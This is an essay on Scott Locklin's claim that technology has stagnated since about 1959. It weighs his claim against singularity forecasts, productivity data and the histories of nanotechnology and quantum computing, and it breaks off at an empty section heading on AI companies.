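# Scott Locklin on technological stagnation and the singularity

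## What Locklin claims: the world of 1959 and the world since

Scott Locklin is an American physicist by training who left research for finance and data science and writes the blog *Locklin on science*. For about fifteen years he has defended a strong form of the stagnation thesis, the claim that technological progress in advanced countries has slowed markedly since the mid-twentieth century. He puts the turning point at about 1959. He argues that nearly every technology that shapes modern life already existed by then, and that later work has mostly improved and spread those technologies. His view contradicts the belief that progress is accelerating toward a singularity, a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by AI, becomes so fast that it transforms human life.

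In *Conditional probability*, Locklin (2026) recalls that his physics education, though good, barely covered conditional probability, which he later found essential in commercial work such as estimating how many times people would see an advertisement. A month earlier, in *Don't go to physics grad school and other cautionary tales*, he described how funding, money and health troubles delayed his doctorate, and how he decided to leave physics afterwards. Around 2010 he was working as a financial analyst in Berkeley, California.

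On his blog, Locklin swears, insults whole professions and exaggerates freely, and he quotes with approval the critic H. L. Mencken's remark that "one horse-laugh is worth ten thousand syllogisms." On his Substack, Locklin (2025) titled one piece *Exercise science is not science* and added in the subtitle that computer science and economics aren't sciences either. His argument is harder to assess because he seldom gives figures, and a sentence that reads as a claim about all technology may be partly a joke.

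### The singularity, according to Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, set out the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce a greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. It might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge admitted that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

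The second half of the argument is that an intelligence greater than ours would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, each in less time than the last. Vinge took this step from the statistician I. J. Good, who had reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would design better machines, which would design better ones again. Writers now call such a machine a superintelligence, and they use "recursive self-improvement" for the cycle in which AI helps build better AI.

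The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Ordinary exponential growth never does this, since a quantity that doubles every two years still has a finite value on every date. Vinge's feedback loop could, in theory, go through infinitely many generations of machines in a finite time. Suppose the first generation takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time never exceeds 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, however many generations there are. No physical process could do this, but the sum shows why predicting a feedback loop is a stronger claim than predicting a rising trend.

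The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the idea, relies more on the trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) briefly described the mechanism as positive feedback, in which each stage of evolution uses the more capable methods of the stage before, so the rate of progress itself rises exponentially. He applies this to both biology and technology. He expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029, and expects the singularity, in which people merge with the intelligence they have created, in 2045.

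Locklin's history of technology bears most directly on Kurzweil, whose forecast extends a curve from the past and loses its basis if the last half-century does not fit that curve. Vinge cared less about the general pace of invention than about superhuman intelligence, which he called the essence of the matter. He also described what the world might look like if superhuman intelligence never came. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design. People would own very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up", and the period would probably look like a golden age and also be "an end of progress". Locklin sees the present in a similar way, but he starts the plateau some forty years earlier and does not consider it a golden age.

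### "The Myth of Technological Progress"

Locklin made the case in "The Myth of Technological Progress", an essay in Alternative Right, a far-right web magazine that Richard Spencer launched in 2010. The magazine's launch date and the essay's half-century comparisons date it to about that year. *The Technological Evolution*, a post on the blog The Glittering Eye, quotes the essay's central passage and introduces Locklin's argument that technology changed the world in almost every conceivable way between 1909 and 1959, but not in the equal span between 1959 and the time of writing.

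Locklin supports the second half of the comparison by listing what people already had in 1959: computers, international telephony, routine commercial jet flight, atomic power, television, the transistor and supersonic fighter planes. Locklin adds that internal combustion engines were about the same as modern ones. The list also includes Lisp, a programming language from the late 1950s that Locklin considers the most advanced there is. Few readers would agree about Lisp, but the rest of the list accurately records what existed, and it is persuasive because a person from 1909 would have recognised so little of it.

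Locklin allows one main exception, space flight, together with what he calls its daughter technology, microelectronics, but he adds that we have mostly abandoned space flight. Computer networks came a year or two after 1959 and, in his view, changed little beyond how people waste time in the office and whom advertisers pay. He grants that computers have made us better at processing information and that more people now hold technological jobs, but he still considers most of the supposed advances since 1959 "refinements and democratization of technologies". He notes that ordinary people can now fly in jets, own computers, and download pornography over what he regards as a form of nineteenth-century telegraphy.

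Locklin's exception for microelectronics is more significant than his tone suggests. Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so Locklin is exempting from stagnation the field that matters most to the people he is arguing against.

The essay claims that progress in some fields has reversed, not just stalled. Crews landed on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody returned in the decades before Locklin wrote. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 until 2003, and then airline travel went back to subsonic speeds. These cases are a problem for any theory in which each stage of technology builds on the last, because the best available capability fell. But cost was a major factor in both, so they are evidence about what governments and passengers will pay for as much as about what engineers can do. Locklin also lists advances that people had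 long described as imminent, including artificial intelligence, a cure for cancer and useful nanotechnology. Artificial intelligence is a weaker example now because the field has advanced since he wrote.

### What counts as progress

Locklin writes that so little has changed because "man's power over nature remains much the same." He implicitly counts a technology as progress only if it lets people do something to the physical world that they could not do before. Lower prices and wider access don't count, so he gives no credit for mass air travel, because a few people could already fly by jet.

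Locklin used different wording fifteen years later, in a review of a book by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil that was part of *Winter Q4 2025 books*. He described a time of enormous progress "which actually changes how people live" and said it had been mostly over for decades. His examples of such progress were refrigeration and gas turbines, which he contrasted with Twitter and a mobile phone that can summon a taxi.

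The two tests often agree, but they give different answers in the cases readers are most likely to raise. A smartphone gives its owner little new power over nature, but it has plainly changed how people spend the day. Wider access to a technology is irrelevant to the first test but may be most of what matters for the second, since a technology that only a few people own changes few lives. Access also mattered in the period Locklin admires. The telephone, the electric light, the car and the aeroplane all existed by 1909, and much of the change by 1959 came from ordinary households becoming able to use them.

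The Glittering Eye quotes Locklin alongside Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science with a similar view, whose comparison is closer to measurable. Nordmann, born in 1956, compares his own life with that of a grandmother who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics, and over those years child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann has seen mainly the growth of information technology. He also names the birth-control pill as equally profound, which is awkward for a cut-off at 1959 because the pill reached the American market in 1960.

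A figure such as child mortality is a better guide to progress than a list of inventions, because nobody has to decide which inventions are important. But once child mortality has fallen by four fifths, no later generation can save as large a share of children as the earlier one did, however good its medicine. Some of the slowdown Nordmann describes may therefore reflect problems that people have already solved.

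### Why progress slowed

Locklin gives two explanations for technological stagnation in his posts from the winter of 2025–26, and he blames institutions in both. He has no single worked-out theory of the causes.

In *Optimizing for old battles*, from January 2026, Locklin argues that an organisation formed to solve a real problem tends to survive the solution and still be working on the same problem fifty years later. Car exhaust is his clearest example. Cars in the 1960s gave off lead, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. Regulators set limits, and exhaust became fairly clean. Regulators have kept tightening them anyway, with new American standards due in 2027, while dust from tyres and brakes, which Locklin now considers the bigger problem, goes unaddressed. He tells a similar story about flame retardants in furniture, which he traces to an old California law, and about adding vitamins and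 iron to rice, which he traces to the Second World War. He calls this process "bureaucratic heat death". He believes the US Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency were once as inventive as NASA in its early years.

The post is about regulation and public health, and Locklin does not offer it as an explanation of what happened after 1959. It can help explain that period only if its argument is extended. If agencies steer money and engineers toward targets from decades ago, less of both is left for anything new. The health examples also vary in strength. Locklin doubts the value of lowering LDL cholesterol, but drug trials and genetic studies support the standard medical view that it is beneficial. He also concedes that he has not fully worked out the case against folic acid in flour.

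The other explanation is government funding of science. In a December 2025 review of Allan Chapman's *The Victorian Amateur Astronomer*, Locklin wrote that people made far more scientific and technological progress when the government was not paying for it. He calls modern science "an elaborate welfare scheme for PhDs". Chapman's book covers Britain from about 1820 to 1920, when landed gentlemen, brewers, blacksmiths and street lecturers made many of the discoveries in astronomy and improved its optics. The few professionals, such as George Airy, worked mainly on navigation.

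That is a jibe, but an essay Locklin reprinted the same month offers a mechanism. Jonathan Katz, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, complains that American universities train about twice as many doctoral scientists as there are jobs for them, because federal grants pay for the training. Those who find posts must compete for grants, and their competitors judge the proposals. An original idea is unproven by definition, so it scores poorly, and scientists learn to propose work their rivals will not criticise. If Katz is right, such a system could employ many more researchers and still produce fewer surprises.

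Locklin's own list from 1959 fits poorly with the funding explanation. Atomic power grew out of the Manhattan Project, the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and air forces paid for supersonic fighters. The transistor is a better example for Locklin, since it came from Bell Labs, the research arm of a private telephone monopoly. A distinction in Turner's *Rescuing Science* (2026) would also help him. Turner writes that before the Second World War American governments mostly funded research with practical ends, such as agriculture and mapping, and that the state became the main patron of basic, curiosity-driven science only in the 1950s. On that reading, the harm came from open-ended academic funding rather than from large state projects with a definite goal. The timing fits Locklin's account well, although many other things also changed in the 1950s.

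Many economists think discoveries have become harder to make as knowledge accumulates, which would explain slower growth without any institutional failure. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, starts from a model by the Nobel laureate Paul Romer in which growth should be proportional to the number of researchers. In postwar America the number of researchers rose, but productivity growth ended up lower than in the 1950s and 1960s. The White House science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities, as Locklin does. The Glittering Eye, though sympathetic to Locklin, leans toward the economists' explanation and suggests that we have already made the easier discoveries.

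These explanations lead to different expectations about the future. Better institutions could undo the damage Locklin describes, whereas harder discoveries would make progress take more work no matter who funded it. The Victorian astronomers don't settle the question. William Lassell, a Liverpool brewer, found Neptune's largest moon in 1846 with a telescope he had built himself. He had no grant, but he found it only seventeen days after Neptune's discovery, before anyone had had much chance to look for moons.

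## Has technology slowed? The evidence and the objections

People who say that technology has stagnated may mean that transformative inventions have become rarer, or that productivity grows more slowly than it used to. Critics often argue instead against the claim that nothing has improved, which almost nobody makes. Jason Crawford, a writer on industrial history who doubted the stagnation thesis before accepting it, explained its limits in *Clarifications on tech stagnation* on The Roots of Progress. The thesis compares recent decades with the peak growth of about a century ago. It applies to advanced countries, not India or China, and does not predict the future.

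Locklin's claim is about inventions, and he does not argue from productivity. He allows for refinement and wider ownership, so he isn't denying all progress. But the passage that The Glittering Eye quotes ends "ultimately very little has changed." That comes close to denying progress in every field except space flight and microelectronics, which he sets aside.

### Measuring productivity

A list of inventions depends on somebody's opinion of which ones matter. Economists try to avoid this by asking how much of an economy's growth its extra labour and capital can't explain. The remainder is total factor productivity, or TFP. The usual formula is

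Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and α is capital's share of costs. A is TFP. Writing g for annual growth, the formula becomes approximately

g(A) = g(Y) − α × g(K) − (1 − α) × g(L)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that American private businesses outside farming raised output by 2.6 percent in 2025, using 2.7 percent more capital and 1.1 percent more labour. If capital's share is about three eighths, the extra inputs account for 1.7 percentage points of that growth, leaving about 0.9. The bureau, working from unrounded figures, puts TFP growth at 0.8 percent.

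Because TFP is a remainder, it absorbs any error in the other terms. TFP can also rise without any invention, for example when firms organise themselves better. Cowen and Southwood point out in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (2019) that it also misses some inventions. (The economist Tyler Cowen popularised the stagnation thesis in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*.) If a new painkiller lets more people go to work, statisticians record extra labour, not better technology. If a hospital buys tablets that make its surgeons more effective, they record investment. These errors distort the trend only if they have grown over time. Cowen and Southwood think they may have, but not by enough to explain the slowdown.

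The best-known figures come from Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist. Cowen and Southwood quote his finding that American economic growth fell from 3.2 percent a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4 percent in 2006–2016. This supports Locklin only weakly, because the faster period begins eleven years after 1959. The slower decade also includes the financial crisis, and total growth depends partly on how many people are working. Gordon's longer comparison, which Crawford cites in *Technological stagnation* on The Roots of Progress, is more useful. Output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014.

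Small differences in growth rates compound. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year multiplies its output by about 2.7 in fifty years, while one that grows by 1 percent multiplies it by about 1.6. At Gordon's earlier rate, output per hour quadruples in fifty years, and at the later rate it multiplies by about 2.2. The slowdown is a large loss, but progress did not stop, since an hour of American work produced about twice as much in 2014 as in 1970.

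TFP growth has not declined smoothly. The older figures below are Cowen's rounded averages, and the newer ones are official estimates for private businesses outside farming.

| Period | US TFP growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1948 | well over 2% | Cowen and Southwood |
| 1948–1973 | about 2% | Cowen and Southwood |
| 1973–1995 | about 0.5% | Cowen and Southwood |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
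| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Productivity growth slowed sharply in 1973, fourteen years after 1959, Locklin's turning point. He could reply that inventions take time to reach factories and homes. Cowen and Southwood suggest that output gains in 2018 may come from what people learned in 2004, or even 1983. A delay of fourteen years is plausible, but if delays vary that much, productivity figures can't confirm his date. The partial recovery from the mid-1990s is also awkward for Locklin, because many economists credit it to computers and he thinks computer networks changed little.

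Some economists have argued that the slowdown is an illusion, because GDP leaves out what people get free online. Cowen and Southwood cite an estimate that Americans value free internet services at about $106 billion a year, well under one percent of GDP. They also cite the economist Chad Syverson, who found that countries with much smaller technology industries usually slowed about as much as the United States. GDP has also always left out such benefits. The price of penicillin, for example, never reflected the lives it saved. Missing benefits could explain the slowdown only if GDP now misses more than it used to, and Cowen and Southwood find no good evidence that it does.

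### More research for the same progress

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Matt Clancy found considerable agreement that improving a technology by the same percentage each year has usually taken more and more research. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, but the research effort behind the doublings grew nearly twentyfold. These figures come from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who measured effort by dividing research spending by scientists' wages. They found similar patterns in crop yields, medicine and the growth of American firms, and later researchers found the same in firms in China and Germany.

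One objection is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. Breeding faster horses may get harder every year, but that stops mattering once somebody builds a car. Bloom's team partly tested this in medicine, where doctors have moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, and found that saving a year of life still took a growing number of clinical trials and scientific papers.

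The harder dispute is about what counts as steady progress. Clancy's example is American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. That was 1.5 percent growth when yields were 100 bushels an acre, but only 1 percent once they reached 150. Bloom's team would say that ideas had become harder to find, while others would say that the same research effort was still producing the same improvement.

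The choice of measure also matters for infant mortality. Freddie deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, a recent restatement of the stagnation case, notes that about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, 30 in 1950, 20 in 1970 and slightly fewer than 6 now. He concludes that earlier generations made nearly all the progress. He is right in lives saved per thousand births, since the rate fell by 70 in the first half of the twentieth century and by only about 14 since 1970. But as a proportion, both falls are about 70 percent. A writer can find stagnation almost anywhere by picking the measure case by case, using percentages for corn yields and absolute numbers for infant mortality.

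Clancy does not conclude that technology has stagnated. Each unit of research may achieve less, but societies have at least partly made up for this by funding much more research. Cowen and Southwood also doubt the most extreme result from Bloom's team, a 41-fold fall in the productivity of American research since the 1930s. Many people counted as researchers spend much of their time on teaching and administration. A comparison over ninety years also has to leave out new fields, where research may be most productive.

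### Computers and the other fronts

Computers are the most obvious objection to Locklin. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, responding to his essay, agreed that much of what people had expected never arrived, and that cars still burned oil for lack of cheap, energy-dense batteries. But Pollack thought Locklin had dismissed computing too easily, since it had brought "qualitative, even revolutionary, changes in the way we live." A commenter at The Glittering Eye argued that a difference in degree eventually becomes a difference in kind, and estimated that all the computers of 1959 combined would have needed years to do the encryption for one secure iPhone login. Another commenter, who did statistical work, claimed to do a job that might have taken ten or even twenty people in 1959.

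Pollack is right about how people live, which is the test Locklin used in his later review of Smil. The office example is a weaker objection, because even a twentyfold gain in statistical work does little for national productivity if few people do statistics. Crawford, who ranks the digital revolution with electricity, admits that its effect is hard to see in the productivity figures and that he doesn't know why.

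Crawford himself argues that technology has stagnated while accepting that computers were a major advance. He divides industry into manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, medicine and information. Between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s, all of them changed fundamentally. Chemistry produced cheap steel, plastics, fertilisers and refined petroleum, which led to cars and aeroplanes. Physics produced the electrical industry, radio and television, and biology produced the germ theory, which led to better sanitation, new vaccines and antibiotics. Since about 1970, he argues, only information has changed on that scale. Computers have helped the other industries, but earlier inventions also had effects outside their own fields.

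This is a better case than Locklin's because it compares like with like, but it depends on how Crawford groups and selects revolutions. He counts computing, telephones and broadcasting as one revolution, and someone who listed them separately would count more. He also names shipping containers and genetic engineering as near misses, and a more generous judge might include them.

The other objections at The Glittering Eye concern materials and biotechnology. The blogger suspected that Locklin was most likely to be wrong about materials, but gave no examples. Crawford sees no new material as important as steel or plastic, and says that carbon nanotubes remain mostly a research project. A commenter suggested that biotechnology might bring longer lives and genetic treatment before birth by 2059, but a forecast can't count against a claim about the past. Synthetic insulin and the mRNA vaccines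 for covid are better evidence. Crawford cites both and thinks a genetic revolution may be close, so biotechnology is the part of his count most likely to go out of date.

### Steady improvement and rare inventions

In a 2016 post at Nintil, José Luis Ricón collected long-run charts of the performance of particular technologies, including coal-fired boilers, solar cells, aircraft engines and computer chips. Most kept improving, and he found no general slowdown around 1970. However, military aircraft had stopped getting faster, and each new drug cost more to bring to approval. Even with these exceptions, the charts are hard to reconcile with Locklin's claim that people have gained little power over nature. An airliner that burns less fuel on the same route, or a field that yields 50% more corn, gives people more power over nature even if it introduces nothing new.

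Ricón's method cannot show whether new technologies are appearing less often, because a technology can be charted only once it exists. He acknowledged this, and when readers called the post a debunking of Gordon and Cowen, he replied that it was consistent with their work. In a later essay, Nintil's *The Great Stagnation*, he accepted that TFP growth had slowed, denied that technology had slowed across the board, and left the question of breakthroughs open.

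One of Locklin's commenters showed how engineering can progress steadily while the economy slows. As an economy becomes more varied, each invention affects a smaller part of it. Suppose that in the eighteenth century farming made up 60 percent of the economy and grain made up 60 percent of farming. A 5 percent improvement in growing grain would then raise total output by 0.6 × 0.6 × 5, or 1.8 percent. In a modern economy whose largest industry is health care, at about 10 percent, an equal improvement across all of health care would add only 0.5 percent.

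Counting important inventions hasn't settled the matter. Cowen and Southwood discuss a study by Jonathan Huebner, who compared 7,198 advances from a published chronology with world population. They place the peak decade in the 1960s, whereas Ricón says any decline in innovation per person began in 1905. Dividing by population can also make a growing world look less inventive even when the number of inventions is rising.

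Scott Alexander answered the stagnation thesis with a story instead of data. In a 2014 post on Slate Star Codex, he imagined telling the year 1969 about pocket computers, free video calls, instant translation, medical scanners and new vaccines. When he adds that some people in 2014 think technology has stalled, 1969's head explodes. The story is an effective reply to anyone who thinks nothing has happened, but one of his readers pointed out that evidence of progress does not refute the claim that progress has slowed. A fair test would also tell someone in 1924 about the antibiotics, television, nuclear power, jet airliners and Moon landing of 1969. Most of Alexander's examples come from information technology, as Crawford would expect, but the long list of drugs, vaccines and scanners suggests that Crawford undercounts medicine.

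Alexander also explains why some impressive technologies were never developed. Companies develop what customers will pay for, and the US government paid for the Moon landing mainly to beat the Soviet Union. He points out that nobody has colonised Antarctica either, though it is a far easier place to live than Mars.

### The figures for 2026

American productivity has recently grown faster than it did in the 2010s. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Growth averaged 1.5 percent a year in 2007–2019 and 2.0 percent since 1987. The 2.1 percent rise is still well below Gordon's 2.82 percent for 1920–1970.

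Shorter-term figures are too erratic to support either side. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the same quarter's growth as an annualised rate, meaning the growth there would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Two quarters earlier, that rate was only 0.3 percent, after officials revised it down from 0.8 percent (Quartz, 2026). TFP is erratic too. It grew by 3.9 percent in 2021 and fell by 1.1 percent in 2022, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). In Britain, McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's *Q3 2026* reports that output per hour rose by 2.5 percent over the year but was only 8.8 percent above its 2019 level, an average rise of about 1.2 percent a year since then.

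DeBoer treats growth of about 2 percent as a sign that language models have not yet changed much. That is a fair description of the economy so far, but it is weak evidence about what the models will eventually do, because new technology can take decades to affect productivity. Output per hour can also rise because firms buy more equipment, which accounted for 0.9 percentage points of the 2.2 percent gain in 2025.

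The economists' version of the thesis is therefore the best supported. Productivity in the United States has grown more slowly since about 1973 than in the half-century before, with a partial recovery around 2000. Crawford's claim that fundamental inventions now come on fewer fronts is plausible, but it rests on his judgement of what counts as fundamental. Locklin makes a bolder version of Crawford's claim and dates the change to 1959, but TFP kept growing at roughly 2 percent a year for another fourteen years.

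## Promised technologies as marketing: nanotechnology, quantum computing and AI companies

Locklin also explains why people keep expecting revolutions that he thinks have mostly stopped coming. In blog essays on nanotechnology in 2010, quantum computing in 2019 and AI startups in 2020, he argued that promises attract money, so a field can stay funded for decades whether or not it delivers anything. The three fields have fared very differently since then, so his argument fits some better than others.

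### Nanotechnology

The American engineer Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which machines would build products by placing individual molecules. MIT Technology Review described tiny mechanical parts, with actual gears and axles. The central device is the assembler, which *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) defines as a device that can position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions.

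Drexler's assemblers would also copy themselves, because one machine working alone would be too slow. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* describes a 1989 experiment in which two IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. It took them 22 hours, or about 38 minutes an atom. At that rate, a single machine would need some 70,000 years to place a billion atoms, which would make a speck smaller than a bacterium. Even with much faster machines, making anything useful would take an enormous number of them working at once.

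Locklin attacked the proposal in August 2010 in "Nano-nonsense: 25 years of charlatanry". He argued that Drexler had speculated far ahead of anything engineers could do, and that nothing useful had come of it. He suggested, but only in vague terms, that Drexler had made serious errors in physics. He allowed that something with similar abilities might exist one day.

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued more specifically that an assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so enough of them couldn't fit around a reaction, and the atoms they moved would stick to them. Drexler replied that assemblers neither have nor need such fingers, any more than enzymes or ribosomes do. Ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, do show that molecular machines can build things to instructions. But they work in water and make one class of product, so they are weaker evidence for rigid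 machines that could make almost anything.

Locklin's complaint about incentives was that ordinary chemistry had been relabelled as nanotechnology. Some scientists in neighbouring fields agreed. Kiel University's *Nano Things and Giga Nonsense*, by a materials scientist, repeats a chemists' joke that nanotechnology has a nine-letter synonym, "chemistry". Trial and Error describes how several existing classes of drug gained the "nano" prefix after the American government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. The initiative's spending rose from roughly $500 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion a year by 2010.

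Brian Wang, who writes the technology blog NextBigFuture, replied to Locklin that molecular nanotechnology was never funded. If so, the lack of an assembler after 25 years is little evidence about whether anyone could build one. The history of the main American nanotechnology law supports Wang. The House of Representatives passed its bill by 405 votes to 19 in May 2003, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). One version of the legislation required a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was technically sound, with a timeline and research agenda if possible. The final law, dated 3 December 2003, instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure. Chemists could already make molecules do this.

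The New Atlantis (2004) reported that the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in mainstream nanotechnology, had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The magazine also argued that politicians had voted for the money because they believed in Drexler's version. Congressman Michael Burgess spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication."

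Wang and Locklin therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both think the money went to something other than Drexler's machines. The lobbying strengthens Locklin's point about incentives. Drexler's promise helped to raise the money, but other people spent it, and their trade association then opposed a study that might have tested the promise. Because Drexler wanted that study, the lobbying also weakens the charge that he was a charlatan.

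Wang's reply supports the idea of assemblers but not the forecast that they would arrive within a few decades. Predicting that a technology will arrive by a certain date also means predicting that somebody will pay for it. The forecasters were wrong about the funding, even if they were right about the physics. The physics remained an open question. The law, as worded in the U.S. Code, covers self-assembly "for the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale", which is broader than The New Atlantis suggested. A 2006 report from the National Academy of Sciences did discuss Drexler's ideas. It did not treat Smalley's objections as decisive, and it suggested more experiments.

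Mainstream nanotechnology has since produced useful things. Quantum dots, crystals a few nanometres wide whose colour depends on their size, improve television screens and won their discoverers a Nobel Prize in 2023. Lipid nanoparticles carry the mRNA in covid vaccines. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* puts federal spending since 2001 at up to $45 billion and also counts computer chips among the field's successes. The chips are a doubtful example, because engineers had been shrinking transistors for decades before the initiative began. The Kiel author recalls that microelectronics researchers were puzzled to learn they had been doing nanotechnology all along. Quantum dots and lipid nanoparticles came from chemistry, so they fit Locklin's description of the field better than Drexler's.

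### Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, a qubit can be in a combination of both. Several qubits can also be entangled, so that one can't be fully described without the others. In theory, a large enough machine could simulate molecules and break much of the encryption now in use. Locklin dismissed the field in a 2019 essay titled *Quantum computing as a field is obvious bullshit*.

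Locklin calls quantum computers "obviously fake". In January 2026 he gave a technical reason for doubting them, taken from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that entanglement would stop looking mysterious once physicists used conditional probability properly. When two players each draw a card from the same deck and one turns over an ace, the other is less likely to hold an ace, although nothing has passed between them. Locklin thinks that if entanglement were only this kind of correlation, a quantum computer would have nothing to exploit.

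Physicists have a test that can tell the two kinds of correlation apart. Two laboratories each receive one particle from an entangled pair, choose one of two measurements, and record +1 or −1. Call the possible results A and A′ in one laboratory, and B and B′ in the other. Now suppose that each particle carries its answers with it, as a card does, and that the answers do not depend on what either laboratory chooses to measure. Then for every pair of particles the quantity

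A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

is either 2 or −2, because one bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2. The average over many pairs cannot be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have repeatedly found averages above 2. This is strong evidence that entanglement is more than a matter of dealt cards.

Locklin writes that he is in no position to judge Jaynes's view, and that entanglement may be exactly what Scott Aaronson thinks it is. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is one of the best-known theorists of quantum computing and has answered its sceptics for years. In *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, he complained that Dyakonov never seriously considered what general principle would make large quantum computers impossible. Jaynes's idea would supply such a principle, but Locklin can't rely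 on it without claiming that it is right.

His remaining argument is about money. He says the one application of entanglement so far is "pumping up fraudulent penny stocks". Many physicists make a milder complaint. In *Quantum computing has a hype problem*, Das Sarma (2022) doubted that the startups would produce anything useful soon, although he supports the research. According to The Next Web's *Oxford scientist says greedy physicists have overhyped quantum computing* (2022), the Oxford physicist Nikita Gourianov accused colleagues of exaggerating to get private-sector pay for academic research. Aaronson is just as harsh about some companies. In *Before we start on quantum*, he tells an imagined person who wants a quantum computer to help pick stocks that "the quantum computing people who seek you as their audience are frauds."

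Aaronson disagrees with Locklin about the laboratory results. He recommends watching the fidelity of two-qubit gates, which is roughly how often a basic operation on a pair of qubits works. In *And yet quantum computing continues to progress* (2024), he recalls that a fidelity of about 50 percent would have been impressive in the late 1990s. Google's 2019 experiment applied 1,000 gates to 53 qubits, each gate with a fidelity of about 99.5 percent, and by 2024 the best figure he had heard was about 99.9 percent. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* (late 2025), he reports that several kinds of hardware had passed 99.9 percent.

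These decimals matter because errors accumulate. If each gate works independently with probability f, the chance that 1,000 gates all work is f^1000, which is about 0.7 percent when f is 99.5 percent, 37 percent when it is 99.9 percent, and 90 percent when it is 99.99 percent. But useful programs may need millions of gates, and even at 99.99 percent a run of a million would almost never succeed. Engineers therefore plan to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and correct errors during the run, which helps only if physical errors are rare enough. Aaronson says the best gates are now accurate enough in theory, though in 2024 he thought practical machines would need about 99.99 percent, and perhaps millions of physical qubits.

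Companies can report real progress in flattering numbers. In 2024 Microsoft and Quantinuum announced that error correction had cut errors by a factor of up to 800. That figure depended on discarding runs in which something had visibly gone wrong. Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, pointed out in a comment on Aaronson's post that the error in each round of a longer computation was about 0.4 percent, almost the same as without the correction. He still found the experiment extremely impressive, because getting even that far is hard.

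Locklin prefers a simpler measure, the size of the numbers that quantum computers can factor. In September 2025 he named a satirical paper by Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus the year's best on quantum computing. They replicated the factoring records with "an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog". But factoring is a poor guide to progress at this stage. As a commenter observed in a Hacker News discussion of Aaronson's late-2025 post, a number like 21 is so small that it is hard not to factor it, so success shows little. With a large number, a single correct answer would prove that the method worked, even if 99 runs in 100 failed. Factoring results may therefore show almost no progress for years and then improve suddenly.

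Gidney suggests a stricter test of whether the sceptics are wrong. He would wait until logical operations fail only about once in a trillion, because today's machines are noisy enough to hide an unexpected source of error. He thinks there is a better than 90 percent chance that at least one group will reach that rate before 2030.

Locklin's case is stronger on usefulness. Aaronson says that the main known applications are still simulating physics and chemistry, breaking encryption and, eventually, modest gains in areas such as optimisation, and that this list has barely changed in 25 years. He also denies that quantum computers already solve practical problems that nothing else could. "Fake" is the wrong word for machines whose error rates have fallen this far, but so far they have little practical use.

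### AI companies

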